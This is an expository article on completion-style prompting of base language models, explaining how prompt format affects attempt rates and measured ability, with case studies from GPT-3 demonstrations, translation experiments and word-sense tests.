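# Completion-Style Prompting and the Hidden Abilities of Base Language Models

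## Base models, chat models and two ways of prompting them

Completion-style prompting means giving a language model the opening of a document and letting it write what comes next. OpenAI's first interface for its language models, which opened in June 2020, worked this way. Chat has since displaced it. By July 2023, a chat interface introduced four months earlier accounted for 97% of GPT usage through OpenAI's API, according to the company's *GPT-4 API general availability*. Completion-style prompting still matters for measuring what models can do, because some models perform a task well when the text leads up to the answer but badly when asked directly.

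### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the output reaches a stop signal or a length limit. To train the model, developers have it predict each next token in a very large amount of human writing and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the source, as Reynolds and McDonell point out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021).

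A base model is one that has had only this training. Much of the early evidence about such models comes from GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its training text came largely from the internet, where the text after a question may be an answer or ten more questions.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced a tuned version of GPT-3, attributed the original model's unreliability partly to its training on next-word prediction. In its example, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This output is useless as an answer but quite a good guess at how the document continues, since a line like that could easily begin a list of exercises.

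### What tuning and chat templates add

OpenAI made the tuned version, InstructGPT, in three further steps. First, people wrote good responses to prompts that customers had submitted, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those responses. People then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

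OpenAI reports that all this used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The small amount of extra training makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. The suggestion also fits the finding that human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. It is hard to believe that the smaller model knew more. However, the raters still preferred InstructGPT when the researchers added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to set it up for following instructions, so the prefix did not close the whole gap.

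A chat model is a model trained further to answer as an assistant in a conversation, but it still works by continuing text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a page in the documentation of a widely used software library for running models, explains how a conversation is turned into text for the model to continue. The developer's program keeps a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for general directions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. A chat template turns that list into a single string by wrapping each message in fixed markers. It usually adds one last marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the string from there.

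According to that page, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and either model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. The page also describes how a model may continue the user's message instead of replying if the developer leaves off the final marker. A chat model's answer is therefore also a completion, because the model is continuing a transcript in which the assistant's reply comes next. Developers can write the first words of that reply and let the model finish it. A base model has not been tuned on such transcripts, so putting the markers around a question may not lead it to answer.

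A completion model is any model that its provider serves for continuing raw text. It may or may not be a base model, which depends on how it was trained. The distinction matters for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played strong chess when given game records. OpenAI served it through the completions endpoint, which takes one free-form string, rather than the chat endpoint, which takes a list of messages. But in its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI described it as an "InstructGPT-style" model, trained similarly to the earlier text-davinci-003, and named babbage-002 and davinci-002 as the new base models. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, also calls it instruction-tuned. Its chess is therefore evidence about completion-style prompting, and only indirect evidence about pure base models. Rerunning the experiments has also become difficult. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 28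 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three models, and by November OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns.

### One task, two prompts

There are two ways to prompt a model to translate the French sentence "Il pleut depuis ce matin" (it has been raining since this morning). One is to request the translation: "Translate French to English: Il pleut depuis ce matin." The other is to write the start of a document. Its first line is "French: Il pleut depuis ce matin." Its second line contains only "English:".

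Either prompt works with a chat model. Reynolds and McDonell found that when the first form failed with GPT-3, the output was most often another sentence in French. They explain that the model's output covers the ways anybody might continue the text, not just how one particular person would. Someone who wrote that request may have had a whole French paragraph to translate, in which case the next sentence would be French. The line could also come from a worksheet. Reynolds and McDonell saw GPT-3 respond to a zero-shot translation prompt with blanks and underscores, as if for a student to fill in.

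Small edits rule out some of these documents. A line break after the French makes an English sentence more likely. Writing "this French sentence" helps further, and so do quotation marks, though a French passage can contain quoted dialogue. The version with the two labels, which contains no instruction, works best because hardly any sensible document puts more French after "English:".

Neither version contains a solved example either, so both are zero-shot prompts. A one-shot prompt has one solved example before the real question, and a few-shot prompt has several. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. The model's parameters stay fixed with all three kinds of prompt. Brown and colleagues conceded that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may need an example to know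 what format to use.

Their own translation tests changed the wording of the prompt as well as the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt was a question ("What is the ... translation of ..."), while the prompts with examples put an equals sign between a sentence and its translation. Any improvement over the zero-shot prompt could therefore come from the examples or from the wording.

Researchers also disagree about what examples do. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Reynolds and McDonell argue that, for many tasks, the examples mostly show the model which of its already learned tasks the user wants. They call this task location. Ten sentence pairs are too few to learn French from, so this view seems right for translation at least.

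### Attempt rate and ability

All of this fits a simple model. The prompt could belong to many kinds of document, and the output is a mixture over them:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | document type, prompt) × p(document type | prompt)

The sum is over document types, and its last factor is the weight of each type given the prompt. A good prompt gives more weight to document types in which the answer comes next.

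*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version, with an integral over hidden "concepts" in place of the sum. In its example, the prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality, so the examples favour that concept and make "Polish" the most likely next word. Under the paper's assumptions, each added example on average reduces the weight of every wrong concept relative to the right one, and with enough examples the right one determines the prediction. This requires each example to give more information about the task than the prompt's odd format obscures, since real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. The proof covers text generated by hidden Markov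 models, which are much simpler than human writing, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how closely GPT-3 follows it. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) also treats the training text as a mixture of tasks and the prompt as something that reweights them.

For reading test scores, two groups of documents are enough: those in which the next passage attempts the intended task, and all the others. Call the share of outputs that attempt the task the attempt rate. If an output that makes no attempt scores zero, then

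observed score = attempt rate × score when attempted

Suppose a model correctly translates 90% of the sentences it attempts. When asked to translate, it attempts only 30% of the sentences, so it scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. With a document-style prompt, it attempts 95% and scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, more than three times as high, though its ability hasn't changed. A second model that attempts 90% of the sentences and gets 30% of those right also scores 0.27, but a prompt that only raises its attempt rate can't lift its score above 0.3. The 0.27 alone doesn't distinguish the two models, which is why Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without the outputs that never attempted the task.

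The multiplication holds by definition, but the assumption that the second factor stays the same when the prompt changes can fail. A prompt that resembles a weak student's homework may produce worse translations as well as fewer of them. The attempts may also be a skewed sample if a model tends to try the easy sentences and write something else when given hard ones.

### What happens with a real base model

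Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, come close to measuring the two factors separately. They tested BLOOM, an open base model with up to 176 billion parameters and training text in 46 languages. Their main prompt had the document form, with a label for each language. With this prompt and no solved examples, language-identification software classed 2,814 of 3,003 English-to-French outputs (94%) as French and 1,998 of 2,507 English-to-Hindi outputs (80%) as Hindi. Adding one solved example raised the Hindi figure to 97%. A prompt modelled on the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot question did far worse. About half of the outputs that should have been in French were in another language, mostly English, and only 10 of those that should have been in Hindi were. Output in the right language is an imperfect sign that the model attempted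 a translation, since a French sentence may be unrelated to the source, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

BLOOM also kept generating text after it had finished a translation. Given a French sentence about a Wi-Fi doorbell, it produced an English translation, then Spanish, German and Italian versions. Bawden and Yvon scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation, so the extra text lowered the scores. When they kept only the first translation, the French-to-English score on their news test rose from 15.5 to 37.2 for zero-shot prompts and from 34.6 to 38.2 for one-shot prompts. Adding one solved example to the prompt had appeared to raise the score by 19 points, but with the extra text removed, it raised the score by only one.

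The English to Hindi result is less clear-cut. With the extra text removed, one example still raised the score from 12.1 to 15.7. Scaling 12.1 by the increase in the share of Hindi outputs gives about 14.7, so the higher attempt rate would explain most of this gain too. This estimate is rough because BLEU pools counts over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores.

In the doorbell case, BLOOM succeeded at the task but the scoring method marked it down, so the case does not quite fit the formula. More recent tests have had the same problem. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the small open model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 before the study's fine-tuning. Spot-checks found step-by-step reasoning that reached correct answers, but on 167 of the tasks the automatic scorer looked for a final answer line, which the model did not reliably write. The researchers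 switched to scoring with a language model that could extract the answer from ordinary prose.

*Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) measures this kind of failure with the response error rate, the share of responses that do not begin with a valid answer option. A high rate suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of the model's knowledge. The rate does not show what went wrong, because a correct answer after a polite preamble counts as an error, just as a page of unrelated text does.

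For base models, the doubt extends beyond format. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating their reasoning, describes an "instruction-following confound": if nobody knows whether the model was trying to give a correct answer, its errors are not evidence about how well it reasons. The confound affects any test that gives a base model a request and counts the correct answers, since a failure could come from either the model's ability or the prompt.

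## What users showed with GPT-3 in 2020, and what a demonstration can prove

Users ran into this doubt as soon as they got access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Many posted prompts and outputs on blogs and Twitter, often to show that GPT-3 could do something that someone else had just reported as a failure. These posts are best read like medical case reports. One well-documented case shows that something can happen but not how often, and people mostly publish the cases that surprise them.

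### Writing the opening of the wanted text

Much of the early advice on prompting came from the writer Gwern Branwen, who spent June 2020 having GPT-3 write poems, parodies and dialogues. In his method, users imagine that a person has already written the text they want, work out how its first few sentences would go, and give GPT-3 those sentences. For example, a user who wants a simple summary of a difficult passage begins by saying that a second-grader has asked what it means. The natural continuation is an explanation that a child could follow.

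When the output goes wrong, Branwen advises working out what kind of document the prompt could have come from. He suggests imagining that a stranger had emailed the prompt with no explanation. If a question about how many eyes a horse has leads to a knock-knock joke, the prompt fits a page of jokes too well and needs rewriting. Typing errors also make the output worse, because careless writing tends to be followed by more careless writing.

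If GPT-3 still drifts, the user also writes the first words of the answer. Branwen needed to do this for literary parodies, because GPT-3 would begin one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Once he had supplied the first two or three sentences of a sample parody, GPT-3 finished it and wrote dozens more.

Few of the early posts include enough information to work out an attempt rate, but Arram Sabeti's *GPT-3* (2020) does. Sabeti gave GPT-3 the title of a story and an invented author's name, under four different opening lines. One introduced an award-winning story, and another read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". He published the first five stories from each prompt. Getting those 20 stories took 24 runs, because four outputs were something else, such as a summary or a copyright notice, so the attempt rate was 83%. Sabeti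 also reports that the quality of the stories varied with the opening line, as he had expected. However, he wrote the prompts, made the prediction and judged the stories himself, knowing which prompt had produced each one.

### Two failures that new formatting repaired

Branwen thought that several scores in Brown and colleagues' paper, including some for arithmetic, understated what GPT-3 could do. GPT-3 was surprisingly bad at sums with large numbers, but he reports that its accuracy rose several-fold when the numbers had commas, as in 12,345. He credits this finding to Matt Brockman, an engineer who had tested thousands of sums of different sizes, and he saw the same effect in a dialogue of his own. Dollar signs helped a little more.

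The likely reason is how GPT-3's software splits numbers into tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *bpe blues +*, found no sensible pattern in how it splits four-digit numbers. The number 3500 becomes 35 and 00, while 4500 becomes 4 and 500, and 4761 becomes 4, 76 and 1. About 96% of four-digit numbers split into two pieces, and the rest stay whole or split into three. Adding two such numbers means lining up digits from pieces of different sizes. Commas limit each piece to three digits and make the splits far more regular.

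Branwen also suggests that people who write out sums may tend to use commas. In that case, the commas would help GPT-3 identify the right kind of document, as the labels do in the translation prompt. If the tokens are the reason, GPT-3 attempts the sum in both formats but does better with commas, so the prompt changes the score when attempted, not the attempt rate. It would also be misleading to call this a hidden ability to add plain numbers, because GPT-3 could add numbers written in a form that suited it.

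Branwen's other example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Admit", for instance, has different senses in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". The word has the same sense in half of the pairs, so guessing gets 50%. Branwen described GPT-3's published score as below chance, though it was practically at chance, and wrote that better prompting could raise it above 70%.

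Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do*, explains that an engineer at his company got GPT-3 to do the task during the 2020 trial by adding an intermediate step. The prompt was a short story in which Tom says the first sentence, somebody asks him what the word means there, and he clarifies that "it is another word for", which GPT-3 then completes. For the "bed" in "rose bed", it supplied "garden" or "yard". Once GPT-3 had defined the word in both sentences, the engineer used a second prompt to ask whether Tom and Jerry, with their two definitions, were basically saying the same thing.

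In August 2020 this method got 442 of 638 pairs right, or 69.3%. That is slightly below Branwen's figure, although the score on nouns alone was 71.6%. The code also contains a note of 67.24%, apparently from an earlier run, so the engineer probably tried more than one version on the same questions. Brockman's own prompts scored lower in 2023. With ten examples, the original GPT-3 model, davinci, scored between 55% and 60% depending on the format. With no examples, it scored 47%.

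On 638 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about two percentage points, so even 60% is unlikely to be luck. GPT-3 had a real but modest ability that the published result didn't show. But the new prompt also made the task easier, because GPT-3 wrote down the two meanings before comparing them, much as it would if asked to reason step by step.

### The nonsense questions

The fullest record of one claimed failure begins with *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020), which tested how closely GPT-3 could pass for a person. Lacker used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which consisted of five factual questions with correct answers in full sentences. GPT-3 correctly answered many ordinary questions, such as how many eyes a giraffe has, but it answered absurd questions as if they were ordinary too. It said that a foot has two eyes, the sun has one eye, there are three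 bonks in a quoit, and it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I.

Lacker thought GPT-3 "doesn't quite know how to say" that a question is nonsense. He also pointed out that his prompt contained no nonsense questions and that a different prompt could change the behaviour drastically. In a document where every question so far has had a straight answer, the next one will probably get a straight answer too. Some of his questions refer back to earlier answers, so he must have kept at least parts of the conversation in the prompt. If the answer that a foot has two eyes was still in the prompt when he asked about the sun, another absurd answer was consistent with the preceding text.

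Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter with a new version of the prompt. He added a prelude describing a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two nonsense questions as examples. GPT-3 then started replying "yo be real." When Sabeti asked how many prompts he had tried, Cammarata said not many, and that he might have been lucky (Sabeti, 2020, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*).

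Sabeti ran the same prompt and looked at the token probabilities. For the question about bonks in a quoit, "yo" had a probability of 35.91%, and "A", which opens an ordinary answer, had 17.50%. When he typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 answered that a quoit has two bonks. The prelude had made "yo" the more likely reply, but the silly answer was still fairly likely.

He then wrote a longer prompt with 13 examples, five of them nonsense, and tried 51 questions one at a time, always taking the most likely token. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions, missing only one about how to calculate the volume of a square. It accepted 29 of the 36 sensible questions. Of the seven it wrongly rejected, five were questions it could not have answered, such as one about Larry Page's Gmail password.

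This tally is slightly generous, because GPT-3 at first also rejected the question of how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of his example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones. GPT-3 then gave a proper answer, and he counted the question as a success.

He also tried eight sensible rewrites of the prompt's nonsense examples, but left them out of the tally. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "How do you spackle a wall?" and "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" But it correctly answered all five sensible questions that he modelled on nonsense from the test, such as how many eyes a chicken has. It seems to have responded partly to whether a question made sense and partly to how much it resembled the prompt's examples. Accepting a question also didn't mean that GPT-3 understood it, since it accepted "Can I walk to mars?" and answered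 yes.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, a user had argued from a similar prompt that GPT-3 could often tell meaningful questions from nonsense. Ernest Davis (2022), responding to the post, suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also saw a problem with the prompt, because a person might say "yo be real" to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. He therefore added "I don't know" as a third option, with one example of each kind of reply.

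Davis asked 25 questions and published all of them. GPT-3 answered seven, five of them correctly. It replied "I don't know" to 14, many of them easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It replied "yo be real" to four, three of which Davis considered meaningful. One asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd question with a clear answer (no, there are nine muses and eight planets). He concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was "certainly not reliable", and he warned that the sample was very small. The three mistaken rejections show that the problem exists but are weak evidence of how common it is, particularly as Davis went looking for odd questions.

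Davis may also have tested a different model from Lacker and Sabeti, who used the base model. He calls his only GPT-3, but the LessWrong post used text-davinci-002, a completion model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and Davis may have used it too.

Cammarata's reply was enough to refute the claim that GPT-3 can't flag nonsense at all. The stronger claim that it can tell sense from nonsense held up much less well when Sabeti and Davis varied the questions.

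### Whether a failure can prove anything

Branwen drew a general rule from cases like these: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In his view, the question is whether any prompt works, so a critic who has tried only one has shown very little. He compares this to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the examiner and can easily fail on purpose, though acing the test by accident would be hard. Sabeti likewise writes that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

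The first half of the rule needs a condition, because some tests are easy to pass by accident. Suppose that a model with no relevant knowledge has a probability p of giving the right answer on each try. If a user makes n independent tries, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability p of guessing correctly is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, so five guesses include at least one right answer 97% of the time. Lacker asked GPT-3 for a line of Ruby code to reverse an array, and it wrote one correctly. For that request, p is so close to zero that a few discarded attempts would hardly matter.

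Readers of a demonstration usually don't know how many attempts it took. Branwen estimates that one GPT-3 poem in three to five was worth showing once he had the prompt right, but this leaves out the prompts he tried first. Discarded attempts may not matter much for a poem, since a good poem is still good if the user threw away four others, but they matter a great deal for a claim about reliability. It is harder to get a good score on a long test with fixed questions just by trying many prompts and keeping the best one. Doing so could not plausibly have turned guessing into 69% on Word in Context, though choosing the prompt on the same 638 pairs may have added a point or two.

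A prompt can also give away part of the answer. Sabeti put two of Lacker's nonsense questions into his examples almost word for word, so they could no longer serve as tests. Announcing that some questions will be nonsense gives away something too, though less obviously. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text, a reader needs evidence favouring nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 to become 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense. If the prompt suggests that a third of the questions are nonsense, 8 to 1 is enough. Two words that rarely appear together might provide that much evidence, even if the reader barely understands the question. GPT-3 still had to pick out the nonsense questions, but Cammarata's prelude made this much easier than the task Lacker had set. Writing the first words of the answer carries the same risk, since the user may be doing the hard part.

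As for the second half of the rule, failures do count for something. Suppose that a model has an ability and that each prompt has a probability q of bringing it out. The probability that n independent prompts all fail is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has an ability and each prompt has a 20% chance of revealing it, 20 independent prompts would all fail only about 1% of the time, so 20 failures would be good evidence that the ability is missing. In practice, nobody knows the chance that a prompt will work, and 20 prompts by one person are often variations on two or three ideas. A defender of the model can also explain each failure by supposing that the right prompt is rarer than anyone thought.

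No number of failures can refute the claim that some prompt would work, because an untried prompt might succeed. The claim is also trivially true if any prompt is allowed, since a user can include the answer and ask the model to copy it. Testing the claim requires agreeing in advance on what the prompt may contain, how many attempts the user gets, and which new questions the final prompt must handle.

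Branwen did not treat the rule as absolute. In one test, on parity, GPT-3 had to choose between 0 and 1. He checked the probabilities, which stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. This is better evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability than a series of wrong answers would be, because even a weak or badly prompted ability would probably shift the odds a little.

Branwen also predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, because the model receives text as tokens, which hide how words are spelled and sound. Many users tried to make it rhyme, some of them to prove him wrong, and he reports that they failed as soon as they asked for new rhymes. These failures are stronger evidence than Lacker's, because different people tried hard and Branwen had given a reason to expect them to fail. One prompt that reliably produced new rhymes would have refuted him.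 OpenAI has since withdrawn the original GPT-3, so nobody can test new prompts on the tasks that users never got it to do.

### How later models differ

In March 2023 OthersideAI, the company Brockman worked for, added newer models to his Word in Context comparison. The table shows some of the scores from its *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023). The three formats with examples are plain text, JSON (a structured data format) and imitation program code. The prompt without examples also imitates code.

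| Model | No examples | Ten examples, text | Ten examples, JSON | Ten examples, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original) | 47% | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| text-davinci-002 | 55% | 39% | 63% | 65% |
| text-davinci-003 | 61% | 68% | 69% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 74% | 75% | 75% |

The score of text-davinci-002 depended heavily on the format. Its 39% with plain text is worse than guessing, which suggests that the format itself caused problems. OthersideAI also called the result weird. GPT-4 scored within two points of its best in every format, with or without examples. This stability may be partly due to memorization, since Brockman warns that the newer models' training data could have included the test questions.

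Current chat models are far more capable than GPT-4 was then, and their tuning leads them to answer questions, so someone who wants a simple summary can ask for one without inventing a second-grader. Formatting still mattered after chat models arrived, though. Putting commas in the numbers raised GPT-4's accuracy on long additions from 84.4% to 98.9%. Branwen's advice still applies to base models, including new ones, much as it did to GPT-3.

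## The translation experiment in which zero-shot prompts beat few-shot prompts

Users had posted cases in which GPT-3 succeeded at a task it had failed after they reworded the prompt, but they seldom measured the improvement. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell, who drew on the posts by Branwen and Sabeti, ran a small controlled experiment on French-to-English translation to test task location, the idea that the examples in a prompt only show GPT-3 what to do. If that is right, a good prompt with no examples should do as well as one with several.

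### The prompts and the scores

Reynolds and McDonell tested Babbage and Curie, two smaller GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's API. They took the test sentences from WMT'14, a standard set of news sentences with reference translations, and scored the output with BLEU. They first recreated OpenAI's prompts, using the question for zero-shot and the equals sign for prompts with examples. API limits restricted them to at most ten examples, whereas OpenAI had used 64.

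They then tried two prompts of their own. The "simple colon" prompt is the document with the labels "French:" and "English:". The "master translator" prompt gives a French phrase followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". More French or a clumsy translation would be an odd continuation of that sentence.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
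| OpenAI's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's format, published scores | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's format, published scores | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
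| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that zero-shot prompts can significantly outperform few-shot prompts rests mainly on the results for Curie, where the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples and OpenAI's format scored 27.9 with ten. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 23.5, below the ten-shot prompt's 25.1, though the master translator prompt scored slightly higher than both. The paper states without qualification that the colon prompt does better than the ten-shot prompt, but this is true only for Curie.

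This comparison changes both the wording and the number of examples. The colon-format prompts differ only in the number of examples, and going from zero to ten raised Curie's score from 33.3 to 33.4 and Babbage's from 23.5 to 24.1. The paper gives no margins of error, but differences this small are probably noise. They are the best evidence in the table that GPT-3 didn't need the examples.

The results with ten examples fit Reynolds and McDonell's explanation less well. On Curie, the colon format still scored 5.5 points higher. Ten French sentences followed by their English translations identify the task quite clearly in either format, so the two scores should have been close if identifying the task were all that mattered. Perhaps the outputs ran on past the translation more often in one format, as BLOOM's did, but the paper doesn't describe where they were cut off.

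OpenAI's published 64-shot scores are the highest in both columns, so the zero-shot prompts beat only the few-shot scores that Reynolds and McDonell could reproduce.

### Baselines that did not reproduce

Reynolds and McDonell got one-shot scores in OpenAI's format that were seven to ten points below the published ones. They suggest that OpenAI had changed its API since publication, or that some settings were unknown. One of those settings may be beam search, which Brown and colleagues used to generate translations. It keeps the four most promising partial translations at each step and usually raises BLEU. If Reynolds and McDonell didn't use it, the scores for their own prompts were lower too, and 33.3 is an underestimate.

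They also had to guess the models' sizes, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed them. They assumed Babbage was the GPT-3 paper's 6.7-billion-parameter model and Curie the 13-billion one. The research group EleutherAI ran the API models on several standard tests and compared the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. Babbage came closest to the 1.3-billion model and Curie to the 6.7-billion one. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage, Babbage scored 54.5% against 54.7% for the 1.3-billion model, and Curie scored 68.5% against 67.4% for the 6.7-billion one. EleutherAI calls the match suggestive but not ironclad.

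The GPT-3 paper's appendix gives BLEU scores for every size, so the comparison can be redone:

| Examples | 1.3 billion, published | Babbage, reproduced | 6.7 billion, published | Curie, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 24.1 |
| 64 published, 10 reproduced | 32.2 | 25.1 | 36.4 | 27.9 |

In the original table, Babbage's zero-shot score seemed to reproduce the published score almost exactly (15.9 against 15.5). With the more likely model sizes, it is more than four times the published score. The correction doesn't affect comparisons between Reynolds and McDonell's own runs, but it brings the colon prompt on Curie above the published one-shot score and to within 3.1 points of the published 64-shot score. On Babbage, the colon prompt is still 8.7 points below the published 64-shot score.

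The published scores support Reynolds and McDonell's argument better than their own experiment does. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.6 to 27.0 when Brown and colleagues replaced the question with an equals sign and one solved example. One sentence pair contains almost no French, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability behind the 27.0. The larger models were also better at French, but the question didn't bring out the improvement. Between 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the zero-shot score rose only from 21.2 to 21.9, while the one-shot score rose from 30.0 to 35.6 and the 64-shot score from 35.1 to 41.4.

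The same appendix has an even odder result for Word in Context, the word-sense test. All eight sizes of GPT-3 scored exactly 0% on it without examples. A lack of ability can't explain this, since guessing gets 50%.

### When one example makes things worse

One solved example in the colon format lowered Curie's score by 5.7 points and Babbage's by 5.5. Reynolds and McDonell examined the outputs and concluded that the example had contaminated the translations. GPT-3 was treating the example's meaning as relevant to the next sentence, as if both belonged to one continuous story. For instance, if the example is about a strike at a port and the next French sentence is about a budget, the model may bring the strike into its translation. Ten examples on different subjects are harder to read as one story, and with ten the scores recovered.

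The same effect can be useful, and Reynolds and McDonell cite other researchers who improved GPT-3's results by picking examples related to each question. They report seeing contamination across a variety of tasks when prompts had few examples, but they publish scores only for translation. They also don't say which example they used, so an unlucky choice could account for some of the drop. When Bawden and Yvon tested BLOOM with prompts that also put a language label before each sentence, one example did not harm French-to-English translation.

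In another case from the GPT-3 paper, giving the model one example lowered its score on a test called LAMBADA. The model is given a passage from a book and has to supply the last word. This is close to what a base model does in training, but nothing in the passage shows that exactly one word is missing. In one passage, two people find a step cut into the rock, and the text breaks off after "there's more than a". The correct answer is "step", so a continuation such as "dozen of them" would be marked wrong even though it is good English.

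Brown and colleagues dealt with this by turning the test into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with an underscored gap, an arrow and then the missing word. The largest GPT-3 scored 76.2% on the plain passages with no examples. In the new format, it scored 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with 15. One example was worse than none at every model size. They suggest that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The smallest model apparently never recognised it, since its score fell from 42.7% with no examples to 22.0% with one and was still 22.0% with 15.

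The plain passages and the exercise differ in format as well as in examples, so the fall from 76.2% to 72.5% could come from the strange format alone. A change of format can't explain the colon prompt's result, because its format stayed the same. The rise from 72.5% to 86.4% is easier to interpret, because only the number of examples changed. The fourteen added passages come from other books and contain no clue to the next missing word, but they make it clear that the answer is one word long.

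Brown and colleagues estimated that 57% of the LAMBADA test passages were in GPT-3's training data, but judged the effect on the scores to be negligible. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) left LAMBADA out of its own comparisons partly because of this estimate. Memorised passages could inflate all three scores, but they don't readily explain why one format did better than another.

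### What task location predicts

Reynolds and McDonell describe a prompt as a way of pointing to something the model can already do. A user can name the task, as in "translate French to English". They compare this to a formula that stands for an infinite sequence, because the phrase covers every French sentence. The two labels of the colon prompt point to the same task without naming it. A user can also point by analogy, such as with a dialogue between a teacher and a student to get patient explanations. Solved examples also point to a task, because repetition is common in human writing. After many sentence pairs, almost the only sensible continuation is another pair, while after one pair the text could still continue in other ways.

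Reynolds and McDonell drew a prediction from this account but did not test it. They had noticed that GPT-3's zero-shot failures were often "catastrophic", meaning that it did not attempt to translate. If examples only locate the task, removing those outputs should make the zero-shot and 64-shot scores similar or even equal. They expected one-shot scores to remain lower because of contamination.

They recommend that benchmarks report a second score that leaves out outputs with no attempt at the task. That score would test this prediction, but they didn't publish one for their own experiment. If Curie translated equally well whenever it tried, its scores of 18.7 with OpenAI's question and 33.3 with the colon prompt would mean that it attempted only about 56% as many sentences with the question. That is plausible, because about half of BLOOM's outputs were in the wrong language when Bawden and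 Yvon used a similar question to ask for French.

With the extra text removed, BLOOM's French-to-English scores are nearly the same with and without an example. Reynolds and McDonell predicted a similar result for zero-shot and many-shot prompts, but here a single example was enough and didn't hurt.

### Recognising a task and learning one

If examples only point to a task, they should still work when their answers are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) on six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest was the base version of GPT-3. All 26 datasets involved choosing an answer from a short list, such as whether a review is positive or negative. They gave each model 16 examples and then replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same list. Scores fell by zero to five points, averaging 2.6 on classification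 and 1.7 on multiple choice. In follow-up tests, models did better with examples that had only wrong answers than with no examples.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the examples' questions with sentences from an unrelated source, most scores dropped by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as the answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. The examples apparently helped by showing the models what sort of text was coming and which answers were allowed.

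Random answers had a small effect partly because several models were hardly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct examples, so they had little accuracy to lose. The experiment also has no direct counterpart in translation, since pairing French sentences with unrelated English ones might well teach the model to write unrelated English.

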